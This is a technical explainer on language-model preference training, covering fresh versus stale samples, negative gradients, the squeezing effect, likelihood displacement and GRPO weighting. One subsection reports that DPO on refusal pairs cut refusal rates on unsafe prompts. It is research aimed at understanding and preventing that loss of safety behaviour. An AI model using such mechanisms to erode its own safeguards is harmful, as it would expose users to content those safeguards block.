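Tajwar and colleagues began with a problem simple enough that they knew the true reward of every response. A prompt is a single token, a response is ten tokens long, and the vocabulary has 100 tokens, numbered from 0 to 99. The starting policy mostly picks low numbers. Each token $a$ earns a reward between 0 and 1, and the response earns the average over its ten tokens. The team compared two reward functions:

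$$R_1(a) = e^{-((a-70)/10)^2}, \qquad R_2(a) = e^{-((a-20)/10)^2}.$$

$R_1$ peaks at token 70, which the starting policy rarely samples, and $R_2$ peaks at token 20, which is near the tokens it samples most often. The starting policy is about eight times as likely to sample token 20 as token 70. That factor compounds over ten tokens, so the policy is about a billion times as likely to produce the perfect response under $R_2$ as the perfect response under $R_1$.

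The team trained a very small transformer to imitate the best of ten sampled responses (best-of-N). They kept the total amount of data fixed and varied how often the policy generated new responses. Sampling more often gave better results with both rewards, but stale data did much less harm when the reward peaked near the starting policy's most likely responses. A lack of room for improvement doesn't fully explain this difference, since the starting policy earns less than half the maximum under $R_2$.

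### Varying staleness in language models

In the language model experiments, the team fixed the number of responses used in each update, $M$, at 64 and varied the number generated at a time, $B$. For PPO, they compared $B$ = 64, 128, 192 and 256. With $B = 64$, every update uses responses from the current policy. With $B = 256$, the policy goes through four updates before it samples again, so the last update uses responses from three updates earlier. Changing $M$ as well would have made the updates more or less noisy, which could have affected the results for reasons unrelated to staleness.

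The team first used response length as the true reward because they could measure it exactly. The policy trained against a reward model learned from preference pairs, as it would with human preferences. There were three tasks:

- **Min Length** rewards short responses. The optimum is an empty response, far from what the starting model writes.
- **Mode Length** rewards responses close to 203 tokens, the average in the dataset and a common length for the starting model.
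- **Skew Length** also rewards short responses, but the team truncated 95% of the responses in the preference data, so most of the data look unlike the starting model's output.

On Min Length, PPO improved faster and produced shorter responses when $B$ was smaller. On Skew Length, fresh samples gave a larger advantage in the reward model's scores. On Mode Length, $B$ made almost no difference. REINFORCE and reward-weighted regression (RWR), which imitates sampled responses in proportion to their exponentiated reward, showed broadly the same pattern, although some runs were unstable.

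Mode Length is weaker evidence than the toy problem because the starting model was already close to the optimum, which left little room for any method to improve it. None of the tasks combined a nearby optimum with preference data unlike the starting model's output, so we can't tell from them whether unfamiliar data alone would make fresh samples valuable.

The team then used AlpacaFarm, a benchmark that simulates human preferences. Pythia-1.4B generated two responses to each prompt, and a gold reward model chose the better one. REINFORCE and RWR both earned higher gold rewards with fresher samples. The team didn't vary the distance to the optimum, but expected it to be large because people tend to prefer longer responses than models usually write.

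### When offline training reaches a distant optimum

Offline training doesn't always fail when the best responses are far from the starting model. The table gives the final results for IPO on the toy problem and DPO on the length tasks.

| Method | Toy problem, far optimum (higher is better) | Min Length, tokens (lower is better) | Skew Length, tokens (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO or IPO | 0.82 | 1.0 | 11.8 |
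| Online DPO or IPO | 0.92 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| PPO | 0.92 | 20.5 | 15.8 |
| Online RWR | 0.88 | 65.5 | 15.8 |

On Min Length, offline DPO did as well as online DPO and much better than PPO, though it took 1.3 hours to train, compared with 0.4 for online DPO. Offline DPO probably did well because length is a simple feature. If the shorter response wins every comparison, the policy can learn to write responses shorter than any in the data. A distant optimum should be harder to reach offline when ordinary responses reveal less about what a much better one would look like.

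Offline DPO fell short on Skew Length, but its results there varied widely. PPO's poor performance suggests that the loss function also matters, including how strongly it lowers the probability of bad responses.

### Reusing samples

Tajwar and colleagues also varied $T$, the number of passes over each batch before sampling again, to test how much a method can reuse its samples.

On Min Length, PPO did about as well with eight passes as with one. Best-of-N improved when $T$ rose from one to two, but many passes made it worse. The team attributes the difference to PPO's clipping, which limits the influence of stale responses. Best-of-N has no such limit, so each extra pass pulls the policy back toward responses from its older version and makes it less likely to explore better ones.

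On Skew Length, PPO did better with two or four passes than with one, but eight made training unstable. Clipping can't fully explain the results, because PPO also used it in the batch-size experiments, where staler data still slowed PPO down.

### When a model's own responses are the worse data

A model that rarely writes good responses may at first learn more from other models' responses. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* compares DPO on pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses from many models, with DPO on pairs sampled from the model being trained. The same preference model labelled both sets. The table shows the change in length-corrected AlpacaEval 2.0 score after one round and how often the model's own responses beat those in the dataset.

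| Starting model | Initial score | Gain from outside pairs | Gain from own pairs | Own responses preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6 | +3.1 | +9.5 | 62% |
| Zephyr-7B, supervised version | 8.1 | +12.7 | +5.6 | 40% |
| Phi-2, 2.7 billion parameters | 5.8 | +0.2 | −1.6 | 23% |

Training on outside pairs first made Zephyr's own samples more useful for further training. After that first round, its responses beat the dataset's in 66% of comparisons. A second round on its own pairs then raised its score by 12.5 points, compared with 3.0 for a second round on more outside pairs. Two rounds on its own pairs gave a score of 19.2, compared with 33.3 when the first round used outside pairs instead.

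The researchers propose using this win rate to decide when to switch from outside pairs to the model's own. Training would use outside pairs while the dataset's responses are better, and the model's own pairs after that. The rule held for most of the models and rounds they tried, including Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B. It failed for Zephyr after a first round of training on its own pairs, when Zephyr's responses won 58% of comparisons but outside pairs still helped more.

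Response quality alone doesn't explain how much Zephyr improved. In the first round, pairs sampled from the stronger Llama model raised its score by only 5.4 points, about as much as its own pairs did. The UltraFeedback responses were worse on average but more varied, and they raised the score more than twice as much. Tang and colleagues likewise found that training the starting model on pairs drawn entirely from a much better policy improved it little.

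### When every sample fails

The problem is worse when the reward is either right or wrong. If every response in a GRPO group fails, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. A model that answers a prompt correctly once in 1,000 attempts will fail every attempt in a group of eight more than 99% of the time.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, propose a measure of whether a model is a good starting point for sampling. If $\pi$ is a policy that does the task well and $\hat\pi$ is the starting model, their coverage profile is

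$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi) = \Pr_{y \sim \pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right].$$

Chen and colleagues measure coverage by the share of the good policy's responses that are at least $N$ times less likely under the starting model. They prove that picking the best of roughly $N$ samples succeeds if and only if this share is small. Suppose the good policy always gives the one correct answer and the starting model gives it once in 1,000 attempts. A hundred samples will include that answer about 10% of the time, and 5,000 samples will include it about 99% of the time. For GRPO, they say only that researchers think some form of coverage is necessary.

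They also trained models on a graph-reasoning task and found that the KL divergence between a model and its training data could keep falling while the model's coverage got worse. KL divergence is an average, so it can fall even when the model loses the rare responses that sampling depends on.

*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tests the extreme case, a graph-search task that the base model couldn't solve. Four training methods never received a reward, even though two of them gave credit for intermediate steps and ran about five times longer than the others. When the base model started with a success rate of about 20%, all four solved the task.

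A low initial success rate hinders reinforcement learning much less than a rate of zero. In *How LLMs Fail and Generalize in RTL Coding for Hardware Design?* (2026), reinforcement learning brought the largest gains on problems that the model initially solved less than 20% of the time, but the success rate stayed at zero on ten of the 156 problems.

Groups with no correct answer are common on hard problems. In *P^2O* (2026), all six sampled answers were wrong on 559 of 1,980 hard mathematics problems. Adding optimised instructions to the prompt raised the average success rate on those problems from zero to 14%, though some of that gain probably came from resampling alone.

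In the toy problem, by contrast, online training did well even though the perfect response was extremely unlikely at first. The reward gave partial credit, so a response with one better token scored slightly higher, and the policy could improve step by step without ever sampling the perfect response by chance. Partial credit has also helped in programming. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), GRPO failed on coding tasks when only programs that passed every test earned a reward. The researchers first rewarded the share of tests passed, then switched back to the stricter reward. After the switch, the full-pass rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps before climbing to nearly 100%.

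A preference reward model usually gives even two bad responses different scores, so preference training rarely loses its signal completely. But favoring the less bad response may not lead the model toward a good one. Xie and colleagues proved that online DPO can stall because it almost never samples the better response.

### Mixing in outside demonstrations

One remedy is to add successful responses from another source. *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced LUFFY, which adds one solution from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, to seven responses from the policy. LUFFY computes GRPO advantages over all eight.

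This makes imitation strongest on problems where the policy's own responses fail. If all seven of them fail, the average reward is 1/8, so the outside solution gets an advantage of 7/8 and each failure gets −1/8. If all seven succeed, every advantage is zero and the update does not push the policy toward the outside solution.

Simply mixing in the outside solutions gave fast early gains, but performance soon levelled off close to that of ordinary online training. Training mainly reinforced the parts of those solutions that were already likely under the policy. With simple mixing, the update for a token with probability $p$ scales with $p(1-p)$, so a token at 1% gets only about 1/25 of the update that a token at 50% gets. LUFFY replaces $p$ in the objective with $p/(p+0.1)$, which gives the rarer token a slightly larger update than the common one.

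With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, LUFFY averaged 50.1% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 45.5% for online training on eight of the policy's own responses. Supervised fine-tuning on outside solutions followed by online training reached 48.2%, so more than half of LUFFY's gain didn't require mixing outside solutions into online training. But LUFFY used 41% fewer GPU hours than the two-stage method.

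An experiment with Llama-3.1-8B tests the effect of distance more directly. Ordinary online training worked on an easy set of problems, but on a hard set its reward fell to zero. LUFFY's reward rose steadily on both.

*MOER* (2026), which builds on the same mixture of responses, describes how training still makes the policy increasingly deterministic and less able to explore. *MAG* (2026) applies the idea to web agents. It reports that ten attempts with plain GRPO produced no lasting improvement, because the policy never completed most tasks even once. The team then added up to two saved expert runs to each group.

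### Using part of a solution as a hint

Outside solutions can also help a policy find successful responses of its own. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) gave the policy the opening of a human-written solution and asked it to finish. They chose the shortest opening that led to at least one success, then trained on equal numbers of problems with and without these openings. The policy learned from its own continuations, not by imitating the human text.

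The experiment used Qwen3-4B-Instruct and 256 training problems that the model had failed to solve in all 128 attempts. The table shows success rates in percent on those problems and on HMMT 2025, a mathematics competition.

| Training | Hard problems, one attempt | Hard problems, any of 16 attempts | HMMT 2025, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 7.4 | 29.1 |
| Supervised, full human solutions | 2.0 | 12.4 | 24.5 |
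| Online, hard problems | 13.6 | 32.9 | 31.0 |
| POPE, hard problems | 15.5 | 42.5 | 37.8 |
| Online, hard and 1,000 easy problems | 2.2 | 25.1 | 37.0 |
| POPE, hard and 1,000 easy problems | 14.0 | 36.4 | 40.5 |

Ordinary online training worked surprisingly well on problems the model had failed 128 times. Many of these problems were probably very hard rather than impossible, so online training could build on the occasional success. A model with a true success rate of 0.6% on a problem has a nearly even chance of failing all 128 attempts.

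Hints helped most when the training set also included easy problems. Without hints, the policy quickly improved on the easy problems, which interfered with learning the hard ones. Encouraging more random token choices didn't make more of the hard problems solvable either.

Qu and colleagues think that what the model learns with hints carries over to problems without them because the model often revisits earlier steps as it reasons, and so learns to succeed from points it could also reach on its own. When they told the model not to repeat or refer to the hint, it solved more problems with hints but did worse without them.

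The source of a demonstration also matters. Qu and colleagues couldn't get LUFFY to train stably on these problems when the demonstrations were human solutions, whose style is very different from the model's own reasoning. LUFFY's original demonstrations came from another reasoning model.

Hints may not be enough when the model lacks a fact it needs. *From Memorization to Absorption* (2026) points out that a base model's samples often don't contain the new facts it is being taught, so reinforcement learning has no correct answer to reward. The paper's method first teaches the facts through supervised fine-tuning, then mixes outside responses into the reinforcement learning stage.

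## What does pushing down bad responses add?

Lowering the probability of bad responses usually makes preference training faster and more effective than imitating good responses alone. But it can take probability away from good responses, particularly when the model would hardly ever give the bad response. Sampling from the current policy reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it.

### Where the probability goes

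A language model gives every option a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Since the probabilities add up to one, lowering the probability of one response raises that of at least one other, and a negative gradient doesn't specify which.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, each with its own logit. A gradient step of size one that lowers $\log \pi_C$ changes the logits by

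$$\Delta z_A = \pi_A, \qquad \Delta z_B = \pi_B, \qquad \Delta z_C = -(1-\pi_C).$$

The table shows the effect of a single step in three cases.

| Response pushed down | A, B and C before | A, B and C after |
|---|---|---|
| C, an occasional response | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.71, 0.26, 0.03 |
| C, a response the model almost never gives | 0.600, 0.399, 0.001 | 0.648, 0.352, 0.0002 |
| A, the most likely response | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.44, 0.44, 0.12 |

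When C starts at 0.10, A gains more probability than C loses, and the difference comes from B, although nobody judged B to be bad. When C starts at 0.001, it can lose almost nothing, yet A still rises by nearly 0.05, almost all of it from B. The update makes the policy more concentrated without correcting a mistake it was likely to make. The change in C's logit is also largest when C is least likely.

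Pushing down A has the opposite effect. It spreads the probability over the alternatives, which is useful if A was a common mistake.

### Mode-seeking and mode-covering

Tajwar and colleagues use one distinction to explain the benefits of both fresh samples and negative gradients. The KL divergence between the policy $\pi$ and the optimal policy $\pi^*$ depends on which of them supplies the responses for the average:

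$$\text{forward: } \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi(y)}\right], \qquad \text{reverse: } \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}\right].$$

Forward KL is high when the policy rarely gives a response that the optimal policy often gives, so minimising it spreads probability over all the good responses (mode-covering). Reverse KL is high when the policy often gives responses that the optimal policy rarely gives, but it increases little if the policy leaves out one of several good responses. Minimising it can therefore concentrate probability on some of the good responses (mode-seeking).

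Suppose the optimal policy gives each of two good responses 49.5% of the time and a bad one 1% of the time. A narrow policy gives one good response 98% of the time and the other two responses 1% each, while an even policy gives each response a third of the time. Reverse KL is lower for the narrow policy (0.63) than for the even one (0.91). Forward KL is lower for the even policy (0.36) than for the narrow one (1.59), even though the even policy gives the bad response a third of the time.

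Both divergences are zero only when the policy matches the optimal one, so a sufficiently flexible model trained to convergence would end in the same place either way. Fine-tuning normally stops well before that, which is why Tajwar and colleagues analyse single gradient steps. With a separate logit for every response and a step size of $\eta$, the change in a response's log-probability is, up to a constant shared by all responses,

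$$\text{forward: } \eta\,(\pi^* - \pi), \qquad \text{reverse: } \eta\,\pi\left[\log\frac{\pi^*}{\pi} + \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)\right].$$

For example, two good responses might each have a target probability of 40%, while the policy currently gives one 10% of the time, the other 1%, and a bad response the remaining 89%. A forward KL step adds $0.30\eta$ to the more common good response and $0.39\eta$ to the rarer one. A reverse KL step adds about $0.25\eta$ and $0.05\eta$. Because the reverse step is larger for the good response that the policy already gives more often, the policy can settle on one good answer quickly, with some loss of variety.

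### What the three lemmas establish

On-policy reinforcement learning minimises the reverse KL divergence to the optimal policy, which follows directly from the exact solution of the standard objective. Tajwar and colleagues extend this result to methods that imitate fresh samples weighted by their reward. On-policy imitation is therefore mode-seeking too, even though it never explicitly pushes down the probability of any response.

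A standard identity from reinforcement learning helps explain why. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the gradient of $\log \pi$ is zero, so subtracting a constant $b$ from every weight $w$ leaves the expected update unchanged:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[(w(y) - b)\,\nabla \log \pi(y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[w(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y)\big].$$

If good responses have a weight of 1 and bad ones 0, subtracting 0.5 from every weight makes training explicitly push down bad responses, but the average update stays the same when the samples are fresh from the current model. Negative weights would therefore add nothing with unlimited fresh samples, though they can make updates less noisy when there are only a few. If the samples are stale or come from another model, the subtraction no longer leaves the average update unchanged. Comparing RAFT with GRPO is a natural way to test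 how much the negative weights matter.

The lemma is also somewhat idealised. Its proof assumes that weighted imitation has the same objective as reinforcement learning, but imitating the best of N samples or weighting samples by exponentiated reward changes that objective. RAFT and ReST also reuse their samples.

A different lemma shows that offline imitation minimises forward KL to the distribution proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}F$ when the reference model generated the responses and each has a non-negative weight $F$. Offline best-of-N fine-tuning is therefore mode-covering, meaning that it trains the model to reproduce the whole distribution of winning responses.

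The lemma on negative gradients is weaker. It considers updates of the form

$$c_1 \nabla \log \pi(y_w) - c_2 \nabla \log \pi(y_l),$$

which include those of DPO and IPO. It states that for any model there is an appropriate set of pairs on which the negative term widens the gap between winner and loser at least as much as imitation alone would. That such data exist doesn't mean that a developer has them. Nor does the lemma show that offline DPO minimises reverse KL. Tajwar and colleagues call it mode-seeking in the looser sense that the probability it frees goes disproportionately to responses that are already likely, as in the softmax example.

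The lemma's second part says when the winner itself benefits. To a first approximation, the negative term changes the winner's log-probability by

$$-\eta\, c_2\, \nabla \log \pi(y_w)^{\top} \nabla \log \pi(y_l).$$

Pushing down the loser's probability raises the winner's if their gradients point in opposing directions, but lowers it if they point in similar directions. Similar responses often depend on the same parameters in the same way, so pairs of them are the most likely to fail the lemma's condition.

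### Testing negatives offline

Tajwar and colleagues tested what pushing down bad responses adds without fresh samples by comparing methods that all trained offline. In their ten-token toy problem, IPO earned more reward than best-of-N imitation, whether the best responses were near the starting policy or far from it. They then added a term to best-of-N that lowers the probability of dispreferred responses. Performance rose significantly in both cases and came close to IPO's. This is the cleanest evidence that the negative gradient helps, because DPO and IPO also differ from imitation in other ways, such as how much weight they give each pair.

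The advantage was smaller when the best responses were near the starting policy. In a simpler version with one-token responses, best-of-N even beat IPO when the optimum was nearby. Similarly, in the tasks based on response length, DPO clearly outperformed imitation of the preferred responses when the optimum was distant, but the two did about equally well when it was close.

DPO also improved on the starting model much more than imitation did in two tests with more realistic preferences. The team trained Pythia-1.4B on AlpacaFarm and Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback, then scored the results with a gold reward model. These are only two datasets, and the models are small and date from 2023. Imitation may have fallen short because training on the preferred responses alone also made the rejected ones more likely, and the gap between their likelihoods ended close to zero.

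*How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (Hamdan and Yuret, 2025) found a similar result on multiple-choice questions. Training on correct answers did little to make plausible wrong answers less likely, but training on wrong answers helped the model identify them. At one stage of training, each negative example improved accuracy much more than a positive example did under ordinary fine-tuning.

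Pushing down bad responses may also help a model generalise. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates the positive and negative parts of the DPO update and tracks the influence of each. The negative part had no clear effect on the targets the model reached on familiar data, but it shaped them on unfamiliar data later in training. The paper suggests that this could contribute to DPO generalising better than supervised fine-tuning.

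### Adding fresh samples

The benefits of negatives and fresh samples are largely additive. In the toy problem, Tajwar and colleagues found that online IPO, which uses both, beat offline IPO, which lacks fresh samples, and online reward-weighted regression, which lacks negatives.

On the length tasks, online DPO did best or tied for best when the optimum was far away, and all the methods did about equally well when it was close. Online DPO also converged much faster than the other online methods. On the task that rewarded the shortest responses, PPO took about 12 times as long and online reward-weighted regression took nearly 40 times as long.

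PPO also combines fresh samples with negative gradients, so having both doesn't guarantee the best result. Tajwar and colleagues think that sampling supplies a good range of responses and that a contrastive loss extracts a stronger, less noisy signal from each batch, though the claim about noise is a conjecture.

### When the preferred response becomes less likely

The DPO and IPO losses can fall while both the winner and the loser become less likely. In the toy problem, contrastive training raised the winners' probability when there were few prompts but lowered it when there were many. On AlpacaFarm, Pythia-1.4B made both responses less likely. On UltraFeedback, Mistral 7B made the winners more likely and the losers less likely. Tajwar and colleagues attribute this difference to the larger model and the more distinct responses in UltraFeedback, where a GPT-4 answer might be paired with one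 from GPT-3.5.

DPO can lower the winner's probability because responses in a real model share parameters. If every response had its own logit, a DPO step would raise the winner's logit, lower the loser's and leave the rest unchanged, so the winner's probability would always rise.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for the fall in the preferred responses' probability. They call it benign if the probability moves to responses that are just as good and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones. They showed both kinds using a single training prompt and one-token answers. In the benign case, training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but the probability moved to variants such as "yes". In the catastrophic case, training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered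 the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the answers whose probability rose most.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model places "Yes" at +1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2 on a scale of agreement, and training can only shift it along that scale. To favour "No" over "Never", it has to move towards agreement. A shift of 2 adds 2 to the logit of "Yes" and subtracts 2 from "No" and 4 from "Never". If their probabilities were 10%, 85% and 5%, they become 86%, 13% and 0.1%. "No" goes from 17 times as likely as "Never" to about 126 times, as the loss requires, but the model now usually answers "Yes".

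Real models represent words in thousands of dimensions, but Razin and colleagues prove that a similar effect occurs. For longer responses, they measure similarity with the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $H^+$ and $H^-$ be the sums of the model's internal vectors over the tokens of the preferred and dispreferred responses. Then

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \|H^+\|^2.$$

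The team trained models on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, grouped by score. Preferred responses gained probability in the groups with low scores, and in the other groups they lost more probability the higher the score. The edit distance between the two responses in a pair didn't predict displacement.

#### A refusal experiment with the model's own responses

Displacement can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT each generate two responses to unsafe prompts. They labelled refusals as better than non-refusals and used a reward model to break ties. DPO on these pairs lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma, even though the labels favoured refusals.

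In more than 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. Training a model to prefer one refusal over another is like training it to prefer "No" over "Never", and it moved probability towards compliance. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop and raised refusal rates. Adding an imitation term to DPO also prevented the drop but raised refusal rates less.

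These pairs came from the model being trained, so on-policy data don't prevent displacement. Pairs from a varied group of other models, with human labels, worked better, and their preferred responses became more likely. The results depended on how different the two responses in each pair were.

But the pairs were on-policy only at the start, because the team never refreshed them. A fully online run, which the team didn't test, might partly correct itself. As the model began to comply, more of its new pairs would contain one refusal and one non-refusal. The responses in these pairs are more distinct, and the refusal is the preferred one.

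### The squeezing effect

In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) describe a related hazard they call the squeezing effect. It generalizes the softmax example. For a simple classifier, they prove that pushing down the probability of one option always raises that of the most likely other option. The probabilities of the remaining options tend to fall, especially if the distribution is already concentrated or the option pushed down was already unlikely.

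They looked for the effect in off-policy DPO on six models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. During training, they tracked the probabilities of the winning and losing responses, paraphrases of both, and unrelated text. Eventually nearly everything they tracked became less likely, including the winning responses.

To find out where the probability had gone, they recorded the probability of the model's most likely token at every position in each winning response. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. Supervised fine-tuning produced a smaller gain on the responses it was trained to imitate, from −130 to −90. DPO had reinforced the tokens that were already most likely, which may explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after too much DPO.

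Longer supervised fine-tuning before DPO made the effect worse because it left the model's predictions more concentrated. DPO shrinks its updates once it has separated a pair, but possibly not by enough. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take images as well as text, attributes squeezing to "easy negatives", which are losing responses that the model can already tell apart from the winners but that still produce large, noisy gradients.

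Ren and Sutherland's remedy is to include the losing responses in supervised fine-tuning before running DPO. This made the model worse at first, and ChatGPT preferred it to a model fine-tuned without them in only 47% of comparisons. After four passes of DPO on both models, ChatGPT preferred it in 69% of comparisons and Claude in 60%. The losing responses were less unlikely when DPO pushed them down, and the model's most likely tokens gained less probability.

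### Why a model's own mistakes are safer to push down

Ren and Sutherland argue that squeezing helps explain why on-policy DPO tends to beat off-policy DPO. Responses from other models are often very unlikely under the policy, whereas its own samples usually aren't.

On-policy sampling also pushes each response down in proportion to how often the policy produces it. In the softmax example, if the policy gives C a probability of 0.001, the average push on C is a thousandth of a full step, and A gains about 0.00005 instead of 0.05. Offline training can apply the full step every time a pair with C as the rejected response comes up. Once the policy stops making a mistake, on-policy sampling also stops producing negative examples of it.

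The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Ren and Sutherland measured squeezing only in off-policy DPO, because it is hard to track a fixed set of responses when the training data keep changing. Their remedy shows that making the negatives more likely helps. This fits the explanation but doesn't show how much of the online advantage comes from less squeezing.

### Training only on mistakes

If sampling makes bad responses safe enough to train on, a model might learn from them alone. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, using mathematics problems with an answer checker. They sampled eight solutions per problem and trained on only the correct ones or only the incorrect ones. The table shows the percentage of problems Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved on MATH and on AIME 2025, a harder competition.

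| Training | MATH, one attempt | MATH, any of 256 | AIME, one attempt | AIME, any of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct solutions only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Incorrect solutions only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, correct ones weighted at 0.1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

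Training only on mistakes improved single-attempt accuracy on MATH nearly as much as PPO and GRPO did, and the model could still solve as many problems in 256 attempts as before training. Training only on correct solutions also improved single-attempt accuracy, but the model could no longer solve some problems that it could originally solve in many attempts. The AIME results for 256 attempts are less certain because the competition has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points.

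The difference is odd because the two objectives are mathematically equivalent. Every solution is either correct or incorrect, so maximising the chance of a correct one also minimises the chance of an incorrect one. With unlimited fresh samples and exact updates, both runs would produce the same result.

The likely explanation is that the team had only eight samples per problem and made several updates from each batch. Reinforcing one correct solution takes probability from all the others, including correct ones that the model didn't sample. After many updates, the model can narrow to whichever solutions came up early. Penalising an incorrect solution instead moves its probability to the alternatives, in proportion to how likely they already are. Entropy, a measure of how varied the model's predictions are, stayed near its original level when the team only penalised incorrect solutions and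 fell quickly when it only reinforced correct ones, which fits this explanation.

Pushing down bad responses helps only if the alternatives are good. Zhu and colleagues describe training on negatives as refining what the model already knows, and the Qwen models they used were already strong at mathematics. With Qwen3-4B's step-by-step "thinking" mode off, training on mistakes raised single-attempt accuracy on MATH to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% the model reached with thinking on, so it evidently had much of the ability already.

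Training on incorrect solutions alone also led to a noticeable decline in performance after a few hundred updates. Including correct solutions at a tenth of their usual weight avoided this decline. These findings may not carry over to preference training, where no response is simply wrong. A reward model's scores are usually compared with the batch average, so the same response can count as positive in one batch and negative in another.

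### Negative gradients in GRPO

GRPO automatically gives negative weights to responses that score below their group's average. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) derives these weights for right-or-wrong rewards, without dividing by the standard deviation. When $k$ of $R$ responses are correct, each correct response gets $1 - k/R$ and each incorrect one gets $-k/R$. If six of eight are correct, each correct response gets 0.25 and each mistake gets −0.75. If only two are correct, each mistake gets −0.25. GRPO therefore pushes hardest against mistakes on problems that the model usually solves.

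The positive and negative weights always sum to zero. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) gives the total size of each side as about $Gp(1-p)$ for a group of $G$ responses with success rate $p$, and proposes a variant that scales down the negative side. The gradients can still differ in size, because unlikely text tends to produce larger ones. *Nautile-370M* (2026) reports that standard GRPO made a 370-million-parameter model worse at school mathematics. When the team scaled the negative part of each update to the same size as the positive part, accuracy improved by 2.4 percentage points.

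This is roughly the opposite of what Zhu and colleagues recommend. The starting models probably explain much of the difference. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 63% of MATH problems before training, so when a mistake was suppressed, the most likely alternative was often a correct solution. Nautile's success rate on its easier problems only rose towards 31%, so suppressing one mistake probably often made another more likely.

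GRPO can also suffer from a form of likelihood displacement, although it trains on recent samples. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) describes cases in which the probability of correct responses barely rises or even falls. A later analysis of models that use search tools, *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025), finds that this gets worse when incorrect responses have low probability under the model or when they closely resemble correct ones.

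When samples are stale, large negative updates can also outweigh the positive ones. If a bad response has become more likely since the model generated it, the clipping that GRPO takes from PPO doesn't apply, and the weight on the negative update grows in proportion to the ratio of the response's current probability to its probability when sampled. *ReSPO* (2026) points out that this weight has no upper limit, while a good response that has become 100 times less likely gets only a hundredth of its normal weight. The problem doesn't arise on the first update after sampling, when every ratio is 1.

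Developers can't simply leave mistakes that resemble correct answers out of training, because the model may also learn the most from them. Hamdan and Yuret found that plausible wrong answers had more influence than obviously wrong ones, and *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) trains a separate model to produce wrong answers with plausible reasoning. Hamdan and Yuret's test was multiple-choice, where the model only has to rank the listed options. When a model writes its own answers, probability can also shift to answers outside the list.

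Part of the difficulty is that GRPO gives every token in a response the same weight, so it can penalise a lot of good reasoning when the final answer is wrong. In *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025), supervised fine-tuning on 19,000 responses with wrong final answers, all from a strong reasoning model, still improved a 14-billion-parameter model substantially on mathematics, though 5–10% less than training on correct responses. A more selective penalty would spare the useful steps. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a longer treatment of the squeezing effect, proposes a score for each token that identifies the harmful ones before the update.

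## How can sampling help when it adds no new preference information?

When online training uses a frozen reward model, all its information about people's preferences comes from pairs that offline DPO could use directly. Swamy and colleagues argue that training a reward model first can only lose information, and ask why doing so still leads to a better policy so often.

### Why the detour shouldn't help

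Their argument rests on the data-processing inequality, a result from information theory. It states that no processing of a dataset can increase the information it carries about its source. Let $P$ stand for people's preferences, $D$ for the recorded comparisons, $\hat r$ for the reward model, $S$ for the new responses and $L$ for the labels that the reward model gives them. Then

$$I(P;\ \hat r, S, L) \le I(P;\ D),$$

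where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Anyone with the comparisons and the starting model could train the reward model, sample the responses and compute the labels without asking people a single further question.

In principle, even sampling is optional, because one could compute the optimal policy by working backwards from the last token of every possible response. This is infeasible for a real language model, which suggests a limit of the argument. The inequality bounds the information in the data, but a training run of a few hundred updates may extract only part of it, and a different training method could extract more.

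### When both routes end at the same policy

Swamy and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, DPO and two-stage RLHF (fitting a reward model, then optimising a policy against it) have the same solutions. The simplest version of this result replaces the reference model with a reward for the policy's entropy.

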